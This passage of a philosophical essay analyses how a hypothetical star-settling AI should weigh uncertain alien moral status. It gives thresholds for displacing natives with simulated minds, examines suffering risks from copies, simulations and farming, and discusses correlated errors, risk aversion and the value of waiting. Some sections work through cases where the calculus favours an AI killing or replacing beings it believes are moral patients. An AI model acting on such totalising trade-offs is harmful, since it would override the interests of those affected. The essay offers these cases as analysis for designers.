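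The R in the second row is misleading because it comes from multiplying ten billion settlers by the planet's share of light. This makes the row seem to protect almost anything that might be a person. If the settlers needed the planet itself, or lived in artificial habitats and used light about as efficiently as people on Earth, sparing the planet would mean losing about ten billion of them, and the threshold would again be about 1.

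With simulated minds, R exceeds H in both rows, so the AI would displace even natives it was certain mattered. Even if sparing the natives meant giving up only the planet's light, that light could support 450,000 simulated minds for each native displaced. These minds are what Shulman and Bostrom call super-beneficiaries, because they need so little energy for each good life.

The threshold would be lower if the natives were better off. If each had a million times a human's welfare, H would be 10^16 and p* for the planet's light would fall to 0.45. The natives might also already be simulated minds, for example if the mineral columns were machines that their builders had left running. If they used their light as efficiently as the AI could, there would be 4.5 × 10^15 of them and the AI would gain nothing by replacing them.

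### Whether a new mind can replace a native

The last two rows follow from treating a new mind as a full replacement for an existing one. In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) discusses this idea as it applies to meat. The Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen claimed that pigs benefit from the demand for bacon, since without it there would be no pigs. On this reasoning, a farmer who kills one pig can make up for its death by raising another whose life is as pleasant as the rest of the first one's would have been.

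Singer thinks that utilitarians who hold the total view must accept in principle that killing an animal does not matter if another replaces it with no loss of value. This treats animals like vessels for something valuable, which can be poured from one into another. He warns against taking the image too far, because pleasure can't exist apart from someone who feels it.

The same reasoning applies to whole worlds of people. In Knutsson's "Suboptimal Paradise" case, nobody suffers, but someone could kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total welfare would be slightly greater. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right. The natives' world could be such a paradise, and the AI would offer a far larger gain in welfare than the slight one in Knutsson's case.

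Singer tries to exempt self-aware beings who want to go on living. He argues that killing them frustrates a desire they already have, and that creating someone else with new desires doesn't make up for it, just as we don't make ourselves thirsty to enjoy a drink. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if other people's preferences can outweigh the desire to live, newly created preferences should be able to as well.

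McMahan agrees with Hart on this point. If satisfying a desire only cancels the lack the desire created, having and satisfying desires never makes anyone's life positively good. Singer avoids the conclusion that it is wrong to have children by adding that lives also contain happiness, love and other goods. But if those goods can outweigh a new person's frustrated desires, enough of them should also outweigh an existing person's desire to live.

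On McMahan's own view, an existing person's interests count for more than the good of creating someone new, which would raise H. If a native's life counts a thousand times as much as a new mind's, p* for the planet's light falls from 450,000 to 450, so the AI would still displace the natives even if it were certain they were moral patients. A native's life would have to count 450,000 times as much to bring p* down to 1, and 4.5 million times as much to bring it down to 0.1.

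McMahan recognizes that large enough numbers outweigh any such priority, and relies instead on a moral constraint against killing people. But he doesn't think the constraint is absolute, and allows that replacing a person could be permissible in principle in extreme conditions. Anyone who rejects replaceability would have to decide whether 450,000 new lives for each death is extreme enough.

*Against Animal Replaceability* proposes a restriction that utilitarians could accept. A new life can make up for a killing only if the killing causes it. A farmer who kills a pig and then breeds another performs two separate acts, so the second pig's life doesn't count in favor of killing the first. Likewise, if an AI killed the natives and later decided to build minds, those minds wouldn't count in favor of the killing. But if the AI closed the gap in its shell, one act would both freeze the planet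 and power the new minds, so the restriction might not apply.

Even a strict total view doesn't require the natives to die if the AI can move them into a simulation. Simulating ten billion minds would use only 10^-15 of the star's computing power. The natives could take places that new minds would otherwise have filled, so the only loss would be the effort of the transfer. However, the AI would have to understand their minds well enough to copy them, and the natives might reasonably doubt that a copy would be the same person.

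Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise between humans and digital minds in which nearly all resources go to the digital minds and humans keep a small share. The *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* explains that both groups might accept this because digital minds would produce so much more. The natives could similarly keep their planet and the light that reaches it, which is less than a billionth of the star's output. On a strict total view, this would still waste 4.5 × 10^15 possible lives, but an AI that gave even slight weight to other moral views might consider the loss small.

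A threshold above 1 reflects a judgment about value, but it is easy to misread as a finding about sentience. For example, a probe might take a planet because p* was 450,000, then record that it found no moral patients. The makers can test for this error by setting p to 1 and running the decision again. If the AI would still take the planet, its decision doesn't depend on uncertainty about whether the natives are moral patients, and further study of their minds would not protect them.

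## Estimating the cost of exploitation and the risk of vast suffering

An AI that takes a planet apart kills or displaces the beings who live there. If it finds them useful, it may instead keep them or make more of them, and the harm then continues for as long as the AI uses them. In the worst cases, this could cause far more suffering than Earth has ever contained.

### What counts as a suffering risk

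In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor call suffering cosmically significant if it is large relative to the expected future suffering that we could influence. Their example is an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. The number of sufferers makes this an s-risk, but it is hardly an existential risk, since there would still be ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one.

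The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb uses a stricter standard in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (2023). Gottlieb points out that settling space would increase suffering simply by increasing the number of beings, because hardly any life is free of it. Gottlieb therefore speaks of a suffering catastrophe only when lives are on the whole vastly worse than they would otherwise have been. The 10^25 unhappy beings would probably not meet this standard, because they would barely change the average. For the same reason, an AI that monitored only average welfare could exploit 10^25 minds without detecting a problem.

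Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering divides s-risks into incidental, agential and natural ones. As DiGiovanni explains in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023), incidental suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Agential suffering is deliberate, whether the motive is cruelty, revenge or a wish to carry out a threat. Natural suffering, such as disease among wild animals, happens without anyone causing it.

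A false negative leads most directly to incidental suffering. The AI doesn't want anyone to suffer, but it thinks nobody is there.

Agential suffering is a risk even when an AI cares about moral patients. DiGiovanni describes a "near miss", in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI good values. Because suffering matters so much to such an AI's decisions, a small error could make it increase suffering instead of reducing it. OpenAI once had a harmless version of this problem, when a bug trained a language model to produce outputs that people rated poorly. Althaus and Gloor add that a ruthless faction could threaten to create suffering to extort concessions from a compassionate one. An AI that over-attributes moral status would be especially easy to extort, because its enemies could also threaten to harm things that feel nothing.

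### Why exploitation can do more harm than destruction

The harm from destroying a population is limited by the number of beings present and the future they would have had. The harm from copying, farming or simulating them has no such limit, because the number of victims grows with an AI's resources.

Suppose the AI finds ten billion natives and uses 1 percent of their star to run copies of them. On Bostrom's figures, the star could support 10^25 simulated minds, so there would be 10^23 copies, or ten trillion for each native. If the AI then settles an empty system and does the same there, it doubles the number of copies, although that system had no inhabitants to harm.

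To avoid destroying the natives, the AI has to leave them their planet and forgo the simulated minds it could create instead, which are worth more than the natives' lives on the total view. But to avoid exploiting them, it may only have to do some of its work slightly less efficiently, so the threshold for stopping exploitation can be much lower.

### Three routes from a false negative to vast suffering

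Suppose the mineral columns' pulses predict their star's flares using less energy than the AI's own software. The AI concludes that the columns feel nothing, scans them, and runs copies wherever it needs predictions. It might leave the original columns unharmed, but if the copies have minds, it is running enormous numbers of minds. The AI will tend to keep the variants that work best, so if distress makes a copy work harder, this selection will increase distress without the AI intending it.

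Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, calls programs of this kind "suffering subroutines". They are useful enough for an AI to run on a massive scale, and similar enough to the brain's pain processes that they might suffer. Tomasik's main example is reinforcement learners, which learn from rewards and penalties. DiGiovanni compares such programs to slaves, whose owners mostly wanted their labor rather than their suffering but gave them too little moral consideration to prevent that suffering. Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025) notes that beings owned like software could be badly wronged even if they didn't suffer, because their lives might be far worse than they could have been and switching them off might amount to death on an enormous scale.

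How easily the AI could avoid this depends on whether it can get the same work from minds that don't suffer. DiGiovanni thinks this kind of s-risk is unlikely if such minds are very easy to design, but that nobody knows whether they are. *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* discusses artificial minds that would run on "gradients of bliss", so that a mistake would reduce their pleasure instead of causing pain. It expresses great confusion about whether this is possible, and doubt that our robot descendants would bother to do it out of altruism.

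Simulation is a second possible source of suffering. After finding one inhabited planet, the AI may try to predict what else it is likely to meet. DiGiovanni suggests that a spacefaring civilization might simulate the evolution of life in detail to predict how other civilizations behave and avoid harmful encounters with them. Many generations of simulated animals might then suffer from hunger, disease and predators, and sparing them would make the simulation less accurate. Tomasik adds that scientists might explore the range of possible minds by simulating them, and that AIs at war might simulate huge numbers of hypothetical battles to choose their next move.

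Earth has roughly 10^19 insects, so a million simulations of a similar planet would contain about 10^25 insects at any one time, as many as there are unhappy beings in Althaus and Gloor's example. Each insect might matter much less than a person. But a policy that protected only what the AI found in space would protect the insects on the planet and not the simulated ones.

To test for this gap, the makers could show the AI the same creature twice, once as an organism and once as a detailed simulation, and compare the probabilities it gives. The two could reasonably differ, since on some theories of consciousness digital minds cannot suffer, but the AI should be able to explain the difference. The AI could also use coarser simulations where they are good enough, since a simulation that represents a herd as a single number, for example, is unlikely to contain anyone who suffers.

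The AI might also farm living beings. If the columns secreted a useful crystal, the AI could plant them on barren planets and harvest them. Factory farming shows how fast such a practice can grow. DiGiovanni reports that people have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and that the number had reached about 70 billion a year by 2020. This industry exists because it is the cheapest way to produce meat. Gottlieb doubts that it exists because anyone enjoys the suffering of cows, pigs and chickens.

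Gottlieb expects lab-grown meat to provide the same pleasure without the suffering, and thinks space settlers will have an extra reason to develop it, because raising livestock in a colony is impractical. Similarly, an advanced AI could probably learn to make the crystal without the columns, so farming might not last. Living things on a planet's surface also use very little of a star's energy. Copies and simulations therefore seem to be the greater danger, although farming could start earlier, before the AI understands how the columns make the crystal.

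### A threshold for exploitation

Let the good lives that all of the AI's resources could support be worth 1 unit. Three quantities then determine the threshold:

- d is the fraction of that value the AI would lose by avoiding the practice.
- s is the share of its resources that would run the possible sufferers.
- w is how many times as bad each suffering life is as a good life is good. (For the natives, w measured how good their lives were.)

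The forgone value, R, is d. If a suffering life takes the same resources as a good one, the harm, H, is s × w. Avoiding the practice is better when the probability that the beings are moral patients who suffer is above R/H, which is now:

p* = d / (s × w)

Suppose that doing without copies of the columns would reduce the AI's output by 1 percent, and that the copies use 10 percent of its resources. If a suffering life is as bad as a good life is good, p* is 0.01 / (0.1 × 1) = 0.1. If it is 100 times as bad, p* falls to 0.001. The table also includes a smaller practice that uses only 0.1 percent of the AI's resources, though avoiding it would still reduce output by 1 percent.

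| w | p* if the practice uses 10 percent of resources | p* if it uses 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

The size of the AI's territory doesn't appear in the formula, because an AI with twice as many stars would have twice as many sufferers and twice as much output to lose.

An AI following the formula can therefore allow vast suffering. In Althaus and Gloor's example, about one in ten billion beings is unhappy. If w is 1, an AI certain of their suffering would give up at most one ten-billionth of its output to prevent it. In practice, ending such a small operation should not reduce output by much more than that. If the copies produce no more per unit of energy than the rest of the AI's economy, shutting them down loses at most about s, so p* is at most about 1/w. The decision is harder when a few sufferers do work that nothing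 else can replace.

The makers could easily overestimate d. If the copies do a tenth of all the AI's work, but other software could take over that work at a loss of 1 percent, d is 0.01. Using the copies' share of the work as d would set it at 0.1 and raise the threshold in the first example from 0.1 to 1. The makers can avoid this mistake by asking what the AI would do after banning the practice.

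The copies might also be moral patients who enjoy their work. Althaus and Gloor acknowledge that processes that could accidentally create suffering could also create pleasure. Suppose the copies, if they have minds, are equally likely to have good or bad lives. When w is 1, these possibilities cancel out and the expected harm is zero. When w is 100, the average loss per mind is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1 = 49.5, and the AI should stop if the chance that the copies have minds is above about 0.002. So w can determine both whether there is any expected harm and how large it is.

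### What could fix w

Gottlieb describes a thought experiment by Althaus that gives a direct way to estimate w. You choose the smallest x for which you would create a world where 100 people suffer extremely and x people live in a kind and intelligent civilization free of involuntary suffering. Someone who answers 10,000 is using a w of 100. But this figure applies only to extreme suffering, and a copy that predicts flares might suffer no more than a bored clerk.

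An answer of 10,000 may also combine a belief about facts with a moral judgment. Someone might think that extreme suffering is 100 times as intense as the happiness in the good lives, or that it is equally intense but matters 100 times as much. People with suffering-focused views, which prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness, usually mean the second. If an answer already includes both and the makers then multiply it by a moral weight, they count that weight twice.

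The researcher Carl Shulman's 2012 blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* addresses the factual part. According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, the post introduced the terms "hedonium", for resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and "dolorium", for the equivalent with pain. Shulman's default expectation, "by symmetry", was that the best hardware for producing pleasure would produce as much per joule as the best hardware for producing pain. The pain of a deadly injury may exceed the pleasure of an orgasm, but Shulman suggests that this difference evolved because dying reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than having sex once increases it. A designed mind need not inherit this imbalance.

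Magnus Vinding quotes the post in *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2022) and objects that Shulman doesn't justify the symmetry. Even if pain and pleasure could be equally intense, Vinding denies that they would matter equally. Nobody in an empty star system needs the happiness it lacks, whereas suffering is a problem for the one who suffers. Some sufferers say that nothing could compensate for what they are going through. Epicurus held that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone. On that view, no pleasure could outweigh suffering, so w has no finite value.

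Knutsson questions whether it makes sense to compare the energy efficiency of pleasure and pain. To compare fear and pride in this way, we would first need to know what a unit of each was, and nobody has settled this for pleasure and pain either. Shulman's question is also about total amounts, not intensity. The most efficient hardware might produce many mild pleasures even if the worst pains were far more intense than any pleasure. The question also leaves out how hard the hardware is to design and build, and pain machines might be easier to build.

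Even a clear answer to Shulman's question would not determine w for the copied columns, because the AI would have optimized them for work, not pain. If the good lives it supports elsewhere are close to the best possible, and the copies are only mildly unhappy, w could be well below 1. But Vinding warns that competition might favor minds driven by extreme suffering, as it seems to have done in the past.

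Good lives also vary in how good they are. Forethought argues that the best experiences are probably far better than most, and the worst far worse. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

The makers may not need an exact figure for w. Suppose the AI gives a 1 percent chance that the copies are suffering, with d at 0.01 and s at 0.1 as before. It should stop using them if w is above 10. Whether w is above 10 is still a hard moral question, but a narrower one than whether w is 40 or 4,000.

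### Suffering on planets the AI spares

An AI can correctly recognize a planet's animals as moral patients, leave the planet alone, and still allow a great deal of suffering. If the animals live as many wild animals do on Earth, disease, hunger and predators will continue to hurt them if the AI does not intervene. DiGiovanni classifies this as a natural s-risk.

Suppose the animals on such a planet together count for as much as ten trillion humans, as on the insect world, and all their lives are bad. The light that falls on the planet could support 4.5 × 10^15 simulated minds, so the animals' suffering adds less than a quarter of 1 percent to the cost of sparing the planet if w is 1, and doubles the cost if w is about 450. If the makers have already reduced H because destroying the planet would end many bad lives, they can't also add this suffering to the cost of sparing it, because that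 would count it twice.

Nobody knows whether most wild animals have bad lives. Many people think they do because so many animals die young, but evolution may have made animals less sensitive to injury when they are almost certain to die soon. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost balancing arguments* gives mayflies as the most convincing example. An adult mayfly lives for a day or two and has to spend that time mating, so avoiding injury may matter little to it. But the post's author thinks the general argument makes implausible predictions or depends on dubious assumptions. The AI would be even less sure about animals with a different evolutionary history.

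The case for intervening is that the AI may be able to help. DiGiovanni mentions vaccines and contraception for wild animals on Earth, and Tomasik describes the philosopher David Pearce's idea of "cosmic rescue missions", probes that would relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. If it would be wrong to let a person die of a disease we could easily cure, it seems odd to ignore the same disease in a trillion animals because they live around another star. Studying the animals for a thousand years before acting might waste almost no starlight, but it could leave them with preventable illness for all that time.

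Tomasik has several doubts about rescue missions. Nobody has found extraterrestrial life, most of it may be bacteria or plants, and even intelligent aliens might lack the kinds of emotions we care about. Environmentalists might insist on leaving alien habitats alone, and others might not want to spend the energy unless they also planned to mine the planet. The first three doubts are about whether to send a mission, and they matter much less once an AI has reached a planet and found animals that probably suffer.

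A better reason for restraint is that the AI could make things worse. If it cured a disease in animals, their population might grow until they starved. Suppose a program has a 70 percent chance of removing 100 units of suffering and a 30 percent chance of adding 100. On average, it removes 40 units. If there is only a 10 percent chance that the animals can suffer, the expected benefit is 4 units, and the program is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If the program is as likely to add 100 units as to remove them, the expected benefit is zero even if the animals certainly suffer.

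DiGiovanni expects better forecasting to make such mistakes less common. The AI could also start on one island, with a treatment it can stop. That would be a poor approach to a planet of persons, because they could tell the AI what they wanted and might want it to leave.

Some people also value undisturbed nature for its own sake. Forethought notes that some environmentalist and suffering-focused views might both want to keep most of the cosmos as a permanent nature preserve, which other views would see as losing most possible value. The environmentalist and suffering-focused views would agree on leaving a barren planet untouched, but they could disagree sharply about a planet full of sick animals.

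If the AI valued nature in this way, it might also try to protect a rare biosphere by copying it onto other planets. DiGiovanni and Tomasik warn about spreading wildlife through space because each new planet could repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history.

### Whether expansion increases suffering

Tomasik estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents, without counting happiness. This is partly because living things on planets capture so little of their star's energy. Suppose an AI ended all the suffering on an Earth-like planet and used the rest of the star's light for computing. The computing would cancel the benefit if it involved just one two-billionth as much suffering per unit of light as life on the planet had.

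The philosopher Phil Torres argued in 2018 that space settlers would split into many species with different cultures, and that these species would live in permanent fear of one another and often fight. Torres also thought that, with so many beings in space, someone would run simulations in which billions suffered, or create new planets of suffering animals.

Ćirković (2018) rejects most of this in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, arguing that aggression is a product of natural selection and that beings who can copy and redesign themselves would probably leave it behind. Wars between stars would also make little sense, since defenders would have an enormous advantage and attackers could find plenty of undefended stars elsewhere. This is a good reply to the prediction of endless war, but suffering subroutines don't require aggression.

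Ćirković accuses Torres of leaving out the benefits of simulations, which Ćirković says would outweigh the suffering "even on the most suffering-averse moral theories". That can't be right, because the strongest form of negative utilitarianism, as Gottlieb explains, gives happiness no weight. Ćirković's stronger points are that wild animals will go on suffering if humanity stays on Earth, and that aliens might settle the same stars and cause more suffering than we would.

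Tomasik works through the last possibility. Suppose that aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering if they settled our region of space, and that settlers with human values would cause half a unit. Let P be the chance that aliens would come if we didn't. Humans should then settle the region if P is above 0.5. But humans might lose control to a rogue AI or to ruthless competitors as bad as the aliens. If the chance of that is 0.5, Earth's expansion causes 0.75 units on average, so P has to be above 0.75. Tomasik thinks that a P this high is hard to defend. Riché's estimates of how much of our share of space others would take if we stayed at home are 64 and 84 percent, one below the 0.75 threshold and one above it.

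Gottlieb compares how much happiness we should expect for each unit of suffering with how much we would require to make up for it. If the expected ratio is higher than the required one, settling space looks good on balance. Gottlieb concludes, without much confidence, that it is. This is compatible with Tomasik's 70 percent, since an expansion could increase total suffering but increase happiness far more. Althaus and Gloor also expect more happiness than suffering in the future, but reject estimates as high as a million to one. They add that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that would be extremely good, so a typical future is less likely to be good on balance.

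Once an AI is expanding, the practical question is what it should build. Tomasik recommends that people who worry about suffering accept space settlement in exchange for stronger protections, such as limits on spreading wildlife and on running suffering simulations, rather than try to stop it. The AI's makers could include such protections in the attribution policy by applying the exploitation threshold to every mind the AI creates, including those it designs from scratch. They would have to do this before launch, while the AI has no economy that depends on those minds and d is still likely to be small.

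## Applying one policy to many star systems

Suppose an AI flags a million systems like the one with the mineral columns, each with the same R, H and probability of moral patients. The losses from sparing them all and from using them all are both a million times larger than for one system, so the threshold is still R/H. If the AI should use one such system, it should use them all, unless the losses don't simply add up. For example, destroying the last planet of its kind might be worse than destroying the first.

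Scale does affect how much effort the makers should put into the policy. Suppose a research project uses resources worth 1,000 units and improves the policy slightly, reducing the AI's losses by 0.01 units per system. The project would be a waste for one system, but it would break even at 100,000 systems and save ten times what it used at a million.

### One mistake in every system

Suppose the policy has a 10 percent chance of being wrong about any one system. If the errors are independent, the AI will make about 100,000 mistakes in a million systems. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number of mistakes typically differs from its average, is √(1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 300. The total will almost certainly fall between 98,000 and 102,000.

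Now suppose that one shared assumption decides every case and has a 10 percent chance of being false. The AI then makes either no mistakes or a million. The expected number of mistakes is still 100,000, but the standard deviation is 300,000.

Real policies fall somewhere in between. For n systems and an error rate of q, the standard deviation is:

√(n × q × (1 − q) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two systems, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If ρ is only 0.01, the standard deviation is about 30,000, a hundred times what it would be if the errors were independent. A policy can therefore be risky overall even if its mistakes in any two systems seem almost unrelated.

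A dust storm that garbles a probe's recording of the columns' pulses causes an error on one planet, but if the AI believes that only living cells can feel, every copy will make the same mistake about every mind made of anything else.

Clatterbuck's *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* raises a similar issue about animals on Earth. Suppose a donor thinks shrimp, honeybees, black soldier flies, mealworms and silkworms each have a 10 percent chance of being sentient. If these chances are independent, a donor who helps all five has a 41 percent chance of helping at least one sentient species. But if sentience is hard to evolve and related species tend to share it, perhaps all invertebrates are sentient or none are, and the donor's chance stays close to 10 percent.

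Life around different stars presumably evolved separately, so whether life in one system can feel may be largely independent of whether life in another can. The AI's judgments will still be correlated, because it applies the same theory of what can feel to every system.

### Which risks to avoid

Correlation doesn't change the expected loss if each mistake does the same amount of harm. An AI that minimized expected losses would therefore be indifferent between making 100,000 mistakes for certain and taking a 10 percent chance of making a million. Many people would not be indifferent, but there are several kinds of risk aversion, and they recommend different policies. Żuradzki criticizes Birch's framework for not separating these kinds of risk aversion clearly enough.

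Clatterbuck compares helping 100 million farmed shrimp with helping 1,000 people. The shrimp have a 10 percent chance of being sentient, and if they are, helping them prevents a million units of suffering. Helping the people is certain to add 40,000 units of well-being. The expected gains are 100,000 units for the shrimp and 40,000 for the people.

Someone who especially wants to avoid the worst outcome will favor the shrimp even more strongly. Clatterbuck models this attitude with a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak. The rule takes the value of the worst outcome and adds the improvement a better outcome would bring, multiplied by the square of the better outcome's probability, so a 90 percent chance of escaping the worst outcome counts as only 81 percent. In the example, this raises the shrimp's advantage over the people from 60,000 units to 150,000.

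Someone who especially wants to avoid making no difference will favor the people. If they apply the same rule to the difference a donation makes, they count the 10 percent chance of helping the shrimp as 1 percent. The shrimp's million units are then worth 10,000, compared with 40,000 for the people.

To see what Buchak's rule implies for the AI, suppose that R is 1 and H is 10 in each of a million systems, and that there is a 10 percent chance that all of them contain moral patients and a 90 percent chance that none do. The 10 percent chance is exactly at the threshold.

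| | Nobody there (90%) | Moral patients everywhere (10%) | Expected loss | Loss under Buchak's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare every system | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Use every system | 0 | 10 million | 1 million | 1.9 million |

Aversion to the worst outcome breaks the tie in favor of sparing the systems, and lowers the threshold from 0.1 to about 0.05. But if each system instead had its own independent 10 percent chance of being inhabited, using them all would lose about a million units, with a standard deviation of only 3,000. With so little risk to avoid, the threshold would stay close to 0.1. So this kind of risk aversion matters mainly when errors are correlated.

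This attitude doesn't always favor sparing either. Suppose that sparing normally loses almost nothing, but has a 1 percent chance of letting something dangerous spread and destroy 100 million units of value. The expected loss is again a million, but the loss under Buchak's rule is 1.99 million, slightly more than for using the systems. The makers need to know which error could do the most damage before they can say which choice this attitude favors.

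Aversion to making no difference gives an even less stable answer, because it depends on the baseline from which the difference is measured. If the AI uses stars by default, sparing a million systems has a 90 percent chance of wasting a million units and a 10 percent chance of preventing a net loss of 9 million. Under the rule, this is worth −0.9 million, so the AI should keep using them. If the AI leaves stars alone by default, using them has a 90 percent chance of gaining a million units and a 10 percent chance of losing 9 million. This is also worth −0.9 million under the rule, so the AI should keep sparing them. The facts are the same in both cases, so the makers could get either policy by choosing which default counts as "doing nothing".

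Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, give a more general reason to distrust this attitude. Suppose a coin toss decides how good the world will be:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + x |

Both options give the world a 50 percent chance of reaching only 10. Option A gives it a 50 percent chance of reaching 20, and option B gives it a 50 percent chance of reaching slightly more, so B is better for the world. But A makes a difference of 10 however the coin lands, while B makes no difference if it lands heads. Under Buchak's rule, an agent averse to making no difference would choose A unless x was above 20.

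Groups of such agents can do worse still. Greaves and colleagues imagine two agents, Rio and Renzo, who can each either save two lives for certain while causing a small harm, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. Exactly one of the two gambles will succeed. If both agents gamble, they save four lives and cause no harm. But if each dislikes the risk of saving nobody, both choose the safe option, which also saves four lives in total but causes the harm twice. Probes that each tried to guarantee their own contribution could repeat this mistake in every system. The makers should therefore apply any risk aversion to the results of the whole expansion, not to each probe's share.

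Clatterbuck also discusses aversion to acting on unknown probabilities. Matt has seen a coin land heads in about half of a thousand tosses, while Pat knows nothing about the coin. Both put the chance of heads at 50 percent, but Pat might prefer a guaranteed $1 to a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $5 on tails. An AI like Pat would avoid committing many resources on the basis of its 10 percent estimate for the columns, and would either favor beings it understood better or put resources into research. But if it planned to fill the star with simulated minds, its doubts about whether they could feel would also be a reason not to use the star.

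An aversion to doing wrong favors sparing a star system if destroying its inhabitants wrongs them and leaving its star unused wrongs nobody. But if the AI's makers have promised the star to settlers who are already on their way, sparing it might wrong someone too. It also matters whether the AI wants to commit few wrongs or none at all. If either all the systems contain moral patients or none do, an AI that uses them all has a 90 percent chance of never wronging anyone. If the chances are independent, it is practically certain to wrong the inhabitants of about 100,000 systems. An AI that cared most about never wronging anyone would therefore prefer correlated errors, while one that most feared a catastrophe would prefer independent ones.

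Some protections are a good idea whatever one's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck adds a program for a million chickens, which are given a 90 percent chance of being sentient. It does better than the programs for shrimp and for people in expected value and under both kinds of risk aversion in the model. Similarly, the makers don't have to decide which kind of risk aversion is right before protecting beings that are numerous and probably sentient.

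### Different criteria in different regions

One way to reduce the risk of a shared mistake is to hedge, by giving the AI's copies different criteria in different parts of the galaxy. Suppose the makers divide the million systems equally among several criteria, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong throughout its region:

| Number of criteria | Average number of mistakes | Standard deviation | Chance of at least one wrong criterion | Chance that all are wrong |
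|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 95,000 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 100 | 100,000 | 30,000 | 99.997% | 1 in 10^100 |

Hedging makes total disaster almost impossible but makes disaster in some region almost certain. With 100 criteria, the AI should expect to treat 10 regions wrongly. If the criteria are rival theories and at most one can be true, some mistakes may be guaranteed. For example, half of the probes might apply the theory that only living cells can feel, and the other half the theory that the right kind of computation is enough. Wherever the two theories conflict, one half will treat its systems wrongly.

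The table also assumes that the makers have many equally good criteria. If the second-best criterion has a 30 percent chance of error, using it for half of the systems raises the average number of mistakes from 100,000 to 200,000. Hedging against a catastrophe might still justify the extra mistakes, but someone has to decide how much extra expected loss to accept.

Greaves and colleagues doubt that an ordinary donor's hedging can come from concern for the world. In their example, Mustafa has $1,000 to give and thinks that each of two health charities has a 50 percent chance of doing no good in the long run. Splitting the money could reduce the chance of achieving nothing to 25 percent. Only aversion to risk in Mustafa's own contribution supports splitting it, because such a small gift hardly affects how good the world is overall. By contrast, the policy of an AI that settles a galaxy could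 determine much of what happens there, so even someone who cares only about how good the world is overall could reasonably want the AI to hedge.

The inhabitants of the unlucky regions would have a serious complaint. Two groups of beings might be alike in every way that matters, yet one would live and the other die because the makers had assigned them different criteria. Hedging within each system avoids this by giving every system the same partial protection. In the earlier example with an H of 1,000, sparing only the planet and its light lost 1 unit and prevented 90 percent of the harm. In the worst case, where all million systems are inhabited, an AI that did this everywhere would lose 101 million units instead of a billion.

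### The value of waiting

The AI can use a spared system later, but it cannot restore one that it has destroyed. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) analyzed the same asymmetry in developing wild land. They showed that preserving the land has extra value if people may later learn how much it is worth. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, but not risk aversion, so it also applies to an AI that only minimizes expected losses.

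In the earlier example of a million systems that are either all inhabited or all empty, with R at 1 and H at 10, acting now has an expected loss of a million units, whether the AI spares the systems or uses them. Suppose the AI instead studies 1,000 of them, leaves the rest unused, and learns whether the systems are inhabited. There is a 90 percent chance that it can use them all and lose nothing, and a 10 percent chance that it has to spare them all and lose a million units. The expected loss falls to 100,000, a saving of 900,000.

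Even if the AI had to leave the 1,000 systems alone forever, it would give up only 0.1 percent of the total, or 1,000 units. Holding back the other 999,000 for a thousand years would add only about 0.2 units to that loss, because stars last so long. The study is therefore worthwhile if it has more than about a 0.11 percent chance of settling the question. Correlation makes a mistake dangerous because it affects every system, but it also makes the study more useful, because a single discovery lets the AI correct the mistake everywhere.

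The AI could also make this calculation badly, by keeping 1,000 systems for study and using the other 999,000 at once. This gives up the same 0.1 percent, but the results would come too late to protect anyone in the systems already used. The plan makes sense only if the AI has many more systems still to reach. The results could get there before the probes, since a message covers a thousand light-years in a thousand years, while a probe traveling at 1 percent of the speed of light needs 100,000.

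If the flagged systems contain many unrelated kinds of beings, studying 1,000 of them will mainly show how common moral patients are. If the AI chooses the 1,000 at random and finds no moral patients, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of the systems have any, because at 0.3 percent there would have been only a 5 percent chance of finding none. That would be enough if p* were 0.01. If p* were 0.001, the AI would need to find about 3,000 systems without moral patients for the same confidence, and if p* were one in a trillion, it would need about 3 trillion, which is more than the number of stars in the galaxy.

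Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that option value can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. If nothing the AI might learn would change what it did, waiting has no option value. Hanemann also found that some standard conclusions need modifying when people can develop land gradually instead of all at once. The AI can also develop gradually, using the five empty planets while it studies the sixth.

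The most serious objection is that the delay may teach the AI nothing useful. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong write that we don't know what consciousness is, what it does, whether it comes in degrees or how it relates to nonconscious processes. A thousand years of recordings would tell the AI a great deal about how the columns behave, but might leave these questions open. The OECD's third condition would then fail. It could also fail if the AI could learn about the columns only by breaking them.

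But the study can be useful without solving the problem of consciousness. It might show what makes the columns grow or crumble, which the AI needs to know before it can protect them while using anything else in the system. It might also show that they are ordinary crystals with no states that could feel good or bad to anyone. The study needs so few resources that a 1 percent chance of a clear answer would be worth about nine times as much as those resources.

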